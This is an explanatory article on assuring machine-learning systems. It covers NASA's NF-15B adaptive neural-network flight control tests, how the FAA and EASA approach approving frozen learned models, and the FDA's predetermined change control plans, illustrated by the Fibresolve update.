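| Configuration | Flown | What the network computed | Learning in flight |
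|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 1999 and 2002 | Aerodynamic coefficients for the current flight condition | None |
| Generation 1 | Summer 2003 | Corrections to those coefficients | Yes, but the controller did not use the results |
| Generation 2 | From early 2006 | Corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands | Yes, and the controller used the results |
| Generation 2a | Results published in 2009 | The same corrections, from different inputs | Yes, and the controller used the results |

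The pretrained network was a frozen model. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes it as a compact substitute for a set of lookup tables. It took speed, airflow angles and surface positions as inputs and produced coefficients that the controller used to calculate its gains. FlightGlobal reported that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second, but Williams calls the network nonlearning. FlightGlobal may have meant the gains, which the controller recalculated continuously.

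The frozen network still had an error, because engineers had trained it on data for square engine nozzles and the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which pitch handling was worse than intended. When the project resumed in 2001, they left the error in place to see whether a learning system could find it.

Generation 1 partly succeeded in estimating the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients in flight. An automated manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds, and an algorithm estimated the coefficients from the aircraft's response. A second network learned the differences from the pretrained values so that it could recall them when the aircraft returned to the same flight condition. The estimated correction to one pitch-stability coefficient was more than 50% of the original value and nearly identical in two manoeuvres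 (0.0025 and 0.0024). A correction to a vertical-force coefficient was much less repeatable, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. The algorithm also could not separate the effects of several surfaces when the pilot's inputs moved them together. Engineers reduced the number of coefficients it estimated from 26 to 13.

In the 2003 flights the aircraft only recorded these corrections. Simulations suggested that using them in the controller would have improved pitch handling. This was a cautious way to test a learning loop, because a bad update could not affect the aircraft. For the same reason, the flights could not show what happens when an update changes the aircraft's behaviour and therefore the data for the next update.

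### Learning to fly with a jammed tail surface

Generation 2 closed the loop. Its controller converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired response, used a simplified model of the aircraft to choose surface deflections, and corrected the remaining error by ordinary feedback. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, then added their own corrections. Each was a weighted sum of its inputs:

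correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The inputs b included commands for all three axes, feedback errors and a constant. The pitch network had seven weights, the roll network six and the yaw network ten. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule, which for a single weight w with input b and error e is

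dw/dt = −G(e·b + L·|e|·w).

G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow too large. The software applied this rule 80 times a second.

Engineers simulated damage by locking the left stabilator, one of two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pull on the stick then produced half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll. In flight, engineers measured a higher roll rate than pitch rate in response to a pitch command.

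This example, with invented numbers, shows how the roll network could correct the problem. Suppose one unit of pitch command causes 0.5 units of unwanted roll, and the network adds w times the pitch command to the roll command. The roll error is then 0.5 + w. If each update lowers w by half the error, w goes from 0 to −0.25, −0.375 and −0.4375, and the error halves each time. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls this approach "direct adaptive" because it reduces the error without needing to identify the cause, which here is the jammed surface.

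NASA also gave the learning loop dead zones, thresholds below which it ignored errors. These kept small errors from constantly changing the weights. In the example, a dead zone of 0.2 would stop learning at w = −0.375, leaving a quarter of the unwanted roll.

### Mixed results in 2006

Two test pilots evaluated the system at 20,000 feet (6.1 km) and Mach 0.75. They flew in formation with an F-18 and tracked another in a 3g turn. They rated the aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 mean Level 1 handling, 4 to 6 Level 2, and 7 to 9 Level 3. NASA's goal was to improve handling by one level after a simulated failure.

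These were the ratings for precise position-keeping in formation, with the left stabilator locked at three different angles:

| Locked position | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
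| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating without learning improved by two points between flights, a larger gain than the network produced in any of the other ratings. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were adapting too, and had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to compensate for the roll. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures first.

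Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of phase and sustain each other. He also found 3g tracking worse with learning when the surface was locked 2° from trim, and his ratings for precise tracking worsened from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both. In the same task with the surface locked at trim, Pilot A found it easier to bring the gunsight onto the target with learning, and his rating for that part improved from 5 to 3. But he also noticed a new tendency to oscillate.

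Learning worked better for a different simulated failure. The canards normally helped to stabilise the aircraft by moving with its angle to the airflow, and engineers reversed that movement to make the aircraft less stable. In one severe case, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements showing that the gain of the pitch control loop could fall by 18% without learning before the aircraft became unstable, and by 44% with learning.

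However, the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre that moved the stick at increasing frequencies, learning kept raising the gain, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but it had less margin against excessive gain. The learning loop did not measure that margin, so it would have reacted only once oscillations began. This is the same kind of drift as in the Rohrs example.

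### How the learning loop missed an oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the cause of Pilot B's roll oscillation by putting the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and holding them constant. With the surface locked 2° from trim, the main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed the roll command into the pitch network. It reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, as intended, but it also distorted the roll response. In the model, setting the weight to zero made the roll response more normal but brought back the unwanted pitching.

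A better remedy was to change one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5, which the model predicted would restore a normal roll response with no apparent drawback. The learning rule failed to make this change because of the dead zone. Engineers had set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw when flying a healthy simulated aircraft fairly aggressively. Formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections, so the roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the pilot was in a roll oscillation. The dead zone therefore filtered out the errors the learning rule needed, much as saturation on the X-15-3 had masked the oscillation that should have corrected the gain.

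The dead zones were that large partly because the network inputs were poorly chosen. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that Generation 2 gave the pitch and roll networks an input, b, that included the output of the ordinary feedback controller. The same error, e, determined both that output and the learning signal. If b is roughly proportional to e, then e·b is roughly proportional to e², which is never negative, so the weight tends to move in only one direction. A delay of four or five computing cycles, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, produced errors that learning could not remove, so the weight kept growing. This raised the gain, and the aircraft could start to oscillate, which produced more error. Engineers used weight limits and large dead zones to contain the growth.

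Generation 2a dealt with the flaw more directly. It removed the feedback controller's output from the network's inputs and used a single dead zone for each axis, set at 2 degrees per second in roll. It also slowed learning during large commands and let unused weights decay towards zero. NASA then locked the left stabilator at trim and compared the versions. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with Generation 2, and 7 with Generation 2a. The average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without learning, 5 with Generation 2 and 3 with Generation 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive pilot rating would need more data.

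The proof, limits and monitors in place for Generation 2 made the experiment safe enough to fly, but they didn't make the learning beneficial.

### What the safeguards examined

Some of the assurance work concerned the learning rule. Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded. This is valuable, but errors are also bounded when an aircraft oscillates steadily, so the proof did not establish that a pilot would find the aircraft easy to fly.

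NASA also had to show that the software carried out the rule correctly. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes running the same test case in the design program, in the generated code, and on the flight computer connected to a simulator. Engineers wrote a pass-or-fail test for every requirement. These tests could not catch Generation 2's badly chosen inputs, because even a flawless implementation would have contained them.

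Tiwari, at the research institute SRI International, applied formal verification to a similar adaptive flight-control law. He wrote the assumptions and the guarantee as templates, which are formulas with some values left blank. A program then searched for values that make the guarantee hold in every case the assumptions allow. The result covers the learning rule rather than one set of weights, but only under those assumptions.

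The weight limits dealt with the consequences of a bad update by restricting how far learning could move each weight. They were much harder to check than the limit on the brake trigger because the worst case could lie inside the range. In the F-15, a roll weight of −0.15 coincided with an oscillation, while −0.5, at the edge of its range, would apparently have stopped it. The effect of each weight also depended on the others. An engineer therefore could not establish safety by testing the ends of each range separately.

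Limiting the networks' commands addressed the consequences more directly. The main danger was a hardover, a sudden and sustained extreme command from the research computer, which had no duplicate. NASA's original monitor disconnected the networks when the aircraft exceeded preset flight limits. In a test with a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor triggered at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor did not trigger.

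Engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which checked the commands themselves. It allowed free movement within a narrow window around the current command, and the window could drift slowly. A network could make a large adjustment to a jammed surface over several seconds, but the limiter slowed the command if the network tried to make the same change at once. If the command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the limiter disconnected the networks and returned control to the conventional system. The limiter reduced the peak in the pitch test to about 2.3 g. It is an early example of a runtime gate, and it worked without using the networks' weights. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance disconnections in normal flying, though aggressive manoeuvres triggered a few. The limiter did not prevent pilot-induced oscillation, because even gentle commands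 can be badly timed.

NASA further limited the consequences by restricting the flight envelope. It cleared the research controller between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95, and ran the 2006 learning tests at only one speed and altitude. It avoided manoeuvres with predicted structural loads above 70% of the design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below that figure, but loads on the ailerons occasionally reached 84%. Engineers had wanted to monitor loads on board, but the model needed too much memory for the flight computer, so control-room staff monitored them instead.

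### Measuring confidence during flight

None of these measures showed during a flight how far to trust what a network had just learned. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a tool for this purpose, which calculates a confidence interval around the network's output while the network is operating. One motive for developing it was the certification of flight software.

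Suppose the output is the input multiplied by a single weight, w, which the data suggest is 0.4 ± 0.1. An input of 1 gives a command of 0.4 ± 0.1, while an input of 5 gives 2.0 ± 0.5, which is five times as uncertain in absolute terms. With several weights, the calculation must also account for how their errors are related, because the errors in two weights may largely cancel for one combination of inputs and reinforce each other for another.

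Researchers also developed a validity index for the Generation 1 learning network. The index measures how trustworthy each output is and can flag outputs in regions where the network has little data or has learned poorly. The flight software already had a simpler check. Before the network could learn from an estimated coefficient, the estimate had to pass tests of its variance and of how much information the data contained. Those tests checked the estimates to be used in the next update, while the confidence interval and the validity index assess the current network.

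A monitor could pause learning or disconnect the network when the interval is wide. A narrow interval means that the data determine the output fairly precisely, given the assumptions behind the calculation, but the output may still be wrong for the aircraft. In the roll oscillation, one network reduced unwanted pitching but made rolling worse in the process. Measuring confidence in each network's output might not have revealed this conflict.

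### Why permission to fly was not a route to certification

Burken and colleagues' 2009 conference slides include the question "How can we certify a Neural Network?" and a note that the presentation leaves some of its questions unanswered. NASA had cleared one aircraft for specific experiments, with test pilots on board and engineers watching from the ground. A civil certificate would have to cover ordinary crews throughout an approved operating domain, as well as damage that nobody had selected in advance.

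Bomben and colleagues write that the system needed significant tuning to perform robustly across its flight envelope, which they say contradicts the promise of handling unforeseen failures. Engineers had often tuned it in the piloted simulator, but the standards for building simulator models did not cover how a surface intended for pitch could affect roll, or the reverse. This interaction was central to the jammed-stabilator tests. Bomben and colleagues also write that a truly robust adaptive system would ideally have an onboard model of structural loads, but they found the available models too complex and unreliable.

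The pilots' evidence would also be difficult to use. During one 3g tracking task, Pilot B's pitch rating moved from 4 to 3 to 5, possibly because the network was still learning. A certification test normally relates a result to a defined configuration, but here the configuration may have changed during the test. Ten years later, Wilkinson and colleagues still treated testing learned values as an unsolved problem in their report to the FAA.

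The fallback controller was also much better suited to the experiment than to real damage. The stabilator was in working order, and software was holding it still. If the networks performed badly, the aircraft could disconnect them, release the stabilator and return to normal flight. NASA ruled out locking the stabilator more than 4° from trim because returning to normal flight would have jolted the aircraft too much. After a real failure, disconnecting the networks would leave the pilot with the conventional controller and a stabilator that was still jammed.

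## Civil aviation: approving only models that no longer learn

Civil aviation regulators have mostly avoided the F-15's certification problems by not allowing the learning loop to run in flight. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are both working out how to approve neural networks that finish learning before they enter service. Both have put off systems that keep learning in flight, largely because the industry's method for certifying ordinary software depends on the software staying the same.

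### From a requirement to a line of code

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Suppose a warning must sound whenever an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The developer breaks this requirement into more detailed ones and eventually writes a line of code:

if height < 500 and gear is up, sound the warning

Under DO-178C, the developer traces each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement that explains its presence. The tests also come from the requirements, so a tester might try 499 and 501 feet. The developer then measures how much of the code the tests ran. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests here: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear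 up. If no test runs a piece of code, usually a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

The amount of work depends on the design assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety.

All this evidence applies to one version of the software. The developer keeps the requirements, code, tests and results under configuration control, which means identifying each item's version and recording every change. If someone later raises the threshold to 600 feet, the developer can follow the traces to the affected requirement, line of code and tests, and much of the other evidence still holds.

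### Where the trace stops

EASA's example applications include a visual landing guidance system, which it studied with the company Daedalean and which uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. As with the warning, the developer can write a requirement, for instance that the system must find the runway from three kilometres away in daylight. But training produces perhaps a million weights, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37 rather than 0.36. The FAA concludes that the learned algorithm is, in effect, its own lowest-level requirement. Designers cannot derive the weights from higher-level requirements, or show by tracing that the weights satisfy them.

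Measuring code coverage also loses most of its value. The code that runs a simple network performs the same operations, mainly multiplication and addition, on every image. Testing it with a single photograph can therefore exercise nearly all of the code but provide almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one. Changes are also harder to contain, because retraining usually alters most of the weights and engineers cannot trace a changed weight to the few tests worth repeating.

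The FAA and NASA are exploring a different kind of assurance argument, based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want, and correctness means that the product behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything in the product that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, tracing code back to requirements can expose code that no requirement called for. But a neural network's unwanted behaviour comes from the same weights as its useful behaviour, so a reviewer may have nothing separate to find and remove.

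Freezing the network solves none of this, but it lets the FAA separate approving the trained model from approving its installation in a flight computer. The model is a mathematical function, and approving it takes new methods. Putting that function into a flight computer is traditional engineering. Existing methods can show that the computer runs the network that training produced, but not that the network is good at finding runways.

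### The FAA's test of control

The FAA classes AI as learned if the algorithm is under the designer's direct control, and as learning if it adapts in the environment where it operates. By this test, the car brake that shortens its own trigger would count as learning, because drivers' complaints determine the trigger after the car has left the factory. If engineers issued a new fixed trigger instead, the brake would count as learned.

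The FAA wants separate assurance methods for learned systems, which no longer change, and systems that keep learning in operation. A designer can assure a learned system during design and validation if that work covers the conditions the system will meet over its lifetime. The aircraft's normal safety programme then covers monitoring. If conditions later move outside the range the designer considered, the programme handles the change as it would for conventional equipment.

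A learning system has no finished version for the authority to approve. The FAA therefore expects assurance either to take place in the operating environment or to form part of the learning process. It is concerned that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual circumstances, and become less safe than it was at approval. It suggests that new regulations might be needed, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. By contrast, it expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, even though the methods for complying with them are not.

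The roadmap gives learning systems a low priority. In July 2024 the FAA estimated that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, while work on learning systems would probably remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

The FAA allows designers to train a learned model further on data recorded in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance and be approved again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often designers can issue updates.

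### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its approach "learning assurance", where "learning" means the training that produces a model before approval. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, cope with unfamiliar data and remain robust. The evidence does not cover parameters that change in service.

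EASA set out the method in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which it published in March 2024. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA's process has two Vs and so forms a W. As mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on a later draft of the paper, explains, one V deals with the data that shape the model and the other with its implementation. For the runway detector, the process would run roughly like this:

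| Step | The developer's task |
|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the detector must do, and in which conditions |
| Data management | Collect and label images, check their quality, and divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the network design, the training method and the measures of success |
| Training | Fit the weights on the training set and tune the design on the validation set |
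| Learning process verification | Measure performance on the test set and check robustness |
| Implementation | Convert the trained model into a form that the flight computer can run |
| Verification of the converted model | Check that conversion and integration have preserved the model's properties |
| Independent check of data and learning | Have someone else confirm that the data and training steps were sound |
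| Requirements verification | Test the complete component against its original requirements |

The model must be verified twice because converting it for the flight computer can change it. The flight computer may store weights with fewer digits than the machine that trained them, and many small rounding errors could change the model's answer for a difficult image.

EASA's data objectives concern correctness, completeness and representativeness. A high average score can hide failures of the last two. If 50 of 100,000 test images show a runway in snow and the detector fails on all 50, its accuracy could still be 99.95%. The developer therefore has to compare the data with the operational design domain, condition by condition. According to mefby, EASA's later draft treats this domain as a substitute for traceability. Nobody can trace an output to a rule, but the developer can show that the evidence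 covered that kind of input.

### What a test set can establish

EASA also wants evidence of generalisation, which means that the model performs adequately on data it has not seen. One of its objectives asks for generalisation bounds. The simplest kind of bound comes from a test set. If the detector fails on a fraction f of n independent test approaches, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate p satisfies

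p ≤ f + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With n = 10,000, the second term is about 0.012. A detector that failed on 1% of the test approaches might therefore fail on as many as 2.2% in service. If it failed on none of them, a tighter bound of about 3/n, or 0.03%, applies.

The calculation assumes that the weights stayed the same throughout the test, that the test approaches had no influence on training, and that they resemble the approaches the aircraft will meet. Freezing the weights guarantees the first assumption. If a detector updated itself after every hundred approaches, each version would have at most a hundred approaches as evidence, and even if it never failed, we could only conclude that its failure rate was below about 3%. Proving that updates never make the detector worse would remove this limit, but that proof would concern the learning loop, and a test set cannot provide it.

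Testing alone cannot show that even a frozen model meets the highest safety standards. For an airliner, authorities expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Developers of conventional software instead rely on traces, reviews and structured tests, but these methods provide weaker evidence for a network's weights.

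EASA accordingly limits how critical a learned component can be. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, only in components below levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Its reasons include the lack of operating experience and the immaturity of some methods for meeting its objectives, such as generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning. For now, it also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component.

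These limits would keep the F-15's networks out of an airliner even if their weights never changed, because a flight controller that could cause the loss of the aircraft is normally assigned level A. Approval might be easier for small drones, where the FAA considers that level D may be appropriate for a system that could cause loss of control, because the likely harm is much smaller. The FAA wants developers to gain experience in such low-risk applications first.

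### Where the rules stand

EASA has started turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning and prepares for two levels of AI: systems that assist people and systems that work with them.

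EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems. It said that certified environments do not permit learning during operations "at this stage". Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. EASA describes this exclusion, like the initial limit on criticality, as a deliberate boundary within which innovation can proceed.

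The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

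Including reinforcement learning in the draft does not by itself permit learning in flight. Reinforcement learning sets a model's parameters through trial and error, all of which can take place in a simulator. A controller that practised a million simulated landings and then stopped learning would be a learned system by the FAA's test. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention permission to learn in operation, and the agency's statements on the 2025 proposal remain the clearest account of its position. For a simulator-trained model, meeting the data objectives depends largely on whether the simulator represents real flight well enough.

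EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has, which is independent of whether its parameters change in operation. For example, a pilotless aircraft could fly with a frozen model, and a display that only advises the crew could keep learning.

Two industry committees, SAE International's G-34 and WG-114 of the European body EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard along the same lines, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The FAA's 2024 roadmap describes it as a standard for learned AI and gives no completion date. EASA's Issue 02 also lists it as work in progress. The FAA planned to publish one or more position papers on specific uses of machine learning in early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. In the meantime, it agrees criteria with applicants project by project.

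### The case for a fixed version

Freezing has practical advantages beyond approval. If 500 aircraft started with the same learning controller and each learned from its own routes, there could be 500 different controllers after a year, and a problem on one might not exist on the others. With a frozen model, engineers who find a defect in one aircraft know that the whole fleet probably has it. Accident investigators can run the same version on the recorded inputs to see what it does. Pilots can train on a simulator that behaves like the aircraft, and the FAA considers it important that users understand how an automated system operates and malfunctions.

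Retraining on the ground also gives people time to notice bad data. If crews tend to switch the runway detector off in poor visibility, the recordings will contain mostly clear weather, and a new version trained on them could become worse in fog. Freezing the model does not remove this bias, but engineers have months to investigate why there are so few foggy approaches. A network that updates in flight may already have learned from the data by the time anyone checks it.

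The most obvious loss is the ability to handle unexpected damage. The F-15 project aimed to build a controller that could learn to fly with a jammed tail surface within seconds or minutes, and retraining and re-approving a model takes longer than that. A developer could train a network on many kinds of simulated damage before freezing it, so that it could recognise a failure and respond without changing its weights. This would help with damage similar to the training cases, but less with the unforeseen failures that motivated the research.

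A network with fixed weights could still change its response during a flight if it carried an internal memory from one moment to the next. This would make it a borderline case under a policy of approving only models that no longer learn. An authority could reasonably treat that memory as ordinary state, like the estimate in a position filter, only if the original evidence covered the values the memory could take.

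### Keeping a frozen model up to date

The regulators' answer to slower changes is to monitor the model, retrain it and approve it again. According to EASA's statements in Halldale, organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

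Fixed equipment can become outdated even if it does not use machine learning. Some infrared vision systems were designed to detect the heat of incandescent runway lamps, and they had difficulty when airports began installing LEDs, which give off much less heat. A similar change could affect a learned runway detector.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 1,000 approaches a day, its detector misses the runway once in every 1,000, and new lamps then double that rate. Over ten days, the operator would expect about 20 misses instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves a count of 10 by about 3, so ten days would be enough to seriously suspect that the rate had risen. If the developer then needs two months to collect data and retrain, six months for assurance and a month to install the update, the old model stays in use for about 280 days after the change, which adds about 280 misses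 at one extra a day.

The operator could stop using the detector at the affected airports as soon as the problem became clear, and crews could land by other means. This in effect shrinks the operational design domain without changing the detector's parameters, and it is much faster than retraining. But it requires a crew or conventional equipment to take over, which an aircraft with advanced automation might not have.

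Monitoring also works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If the detector missed one runway in a million, the same fleet would expect one miss in about three years and 10 in about 27 years, so a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed for most of an aircraft's working life. For the most dangerous failures, operators therefore cannot wait for the failure rate to change and have to look for earlier signs, such as images unlike those in the training data. This is another reason to start with systems whose failures are minor.

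Limits on access to data could slow retraining further. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that organisations should use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' specific collective consent. It wants this use to stay within the scope of the originally certified system, and opposes manufacturers pooling the data for commercial purposes. Depending on how an agreement defined that scope, a manufacturer might have no right to train on its recordings of the new runway lamps, even if they were excellent.

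According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 includes two ideas that might help. One is "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather evidence. A developer could run a new detector alongside the approved one and compare their outputs before the new version influenced the flight. This is close to what NASA did in 2003, when the F-15 recorded its learned corrections without using them, and it has the same limitation. It can show whether the detector recognises runways, but not how crews or an autopilot would respond to its output.

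The other idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally focused on the harm a system could do if it failed. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably made operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could be reasonable for an update that corrects a known weakness, because delaying the update leaves the weakness in service. But a developer eager to release an update may overestimate its benefit.

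Repeating less of the assurance work would probably save the most. The FAA wants methods that are sufficient for a revision and proportionate to it. If the runway detector keeps the same requirements, network design and flight computer, the developer could reuse much of the evidence for those parts of the W. The data, training and test results would still be new. The test set would also need replacing from time to time, because developers who repeatedly choose the version with the best score begin to fit their model to the test. Aviation has no settled method yet for deciding how much of a network's assurance evidence still applies after retraining, whereas the US medical-device regulator already lets manufacturers agree a plan for some updates in advance.

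## Medical devices: approving the update process in advance

Most medical devices that use machine learning run frozen models, as learned systems in aviation do. In the United States, though, a manufacturer can get some updates approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan without a new application.

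Devices reach the US market by three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Most others go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. For all three routes, a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness generally requires another submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed change control plans in 2019 to ease this burden, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

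### What goes into a plan

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release those changes, including the pass marks for the tests. The impact assessment covers the benefits of the changes against their risks, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

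Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. It could list "retrain on images from two more models of scanner" as a modification. The protocol might require 500 independent test scans and a minimum sensitivity (the share of patients with bleeding whom the software flags). In the impact assessment, the company might note that the new version could perform worse on images from the old scanners, so it will test performance on those images separately.

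The description therefore limits what the learning loop may change, and the protocol contains the release test. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) discusses the December 2024 version of the guidance, under which a plan should contain only a limited number of specific modifications. This limit matters because a test designed for one kind of change may miss the harm from another.

### Fibresolve's first update

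Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence before resorting to invasive tests such as a biopsy.

The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, with reservations. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* reports a test on 300 patients in which the software found 41% of IPF cases and an expert panel found 13%. The software's specificity, the share of patients without IPF that it left unflagged, was 87%, compared with 96% for the panel. The FDA disagreed with how the study defined success and saw only a "small probable benefit". It also required a further study after release, because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment.

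FDA (2025) cleared the change control plan later, in November 2025. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add other inputs alongside the CT scan. Each new version must be at least non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The public summary of the impact assessment gives little detail. It lists the same risk for all three changes, a loss of clinical performance or generalisability, and the same remedy, evaluating the model on the test set and testing the code.

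*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The paper dates the plan to the original 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's letter shows that the plan was added later.

The new data were extra measurements of the original patients. Version 2 uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. Imvaria trained a second network on these measurements and the original development scans, then combined its output with that of the first network. The measurements were available for 63% of the training cases. If a patient has no vital capacity result, the system uses version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call this a single modification, although it changed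 both the architecture and the inputs.

For the release test, Imvaria ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original authorisation, none of whom were in the training data. The protocol set a margin of 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all scans | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity, all scans | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
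| Sensitivity, thin-slice scans | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Specificity, thin-slice scans | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

The thin-slice scans matter most because they are the kind Fibresolve is meant to analyse. Across all scans, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 easily passed. It is less clear whether version 2 is better than version 1. The published percentages imply that the versions disagreed on 10 patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

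Imvaria also tested version 2 against fixed thresholds of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. On this test set, the sensitivity threshold was much stricter than the 10-point margin. The margin looks very generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41%, since a fall to 31% would lose a quarter of the cases it finds. But to show that its sensitivity is above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients, one fewer than version 1 found.

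Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues recommend version 2 as the primary model but give no deployment date. An update within the plan needs no further clearance, though Imvaria must still review, approve and document it under the FDA's quality rules. The larger gap is that the test set reused the old scans, which allowed a precise comparison between versions but could not show how well either one works on the modern scanners that had worried the FDA.

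### Changes outside a plan

A plan cannot cover every change a manufacturer might want to make. The FDA's letter to Imvaria requires a new submission if a departure from the plan significantly affects safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. Selling the changed device without one would break the law. Fibresolve's plan also requires Imvaria to keep the original inputs, so the company could not use the plan to replace CT scans with chest X-rays. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of a different group of devices, says more generally that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

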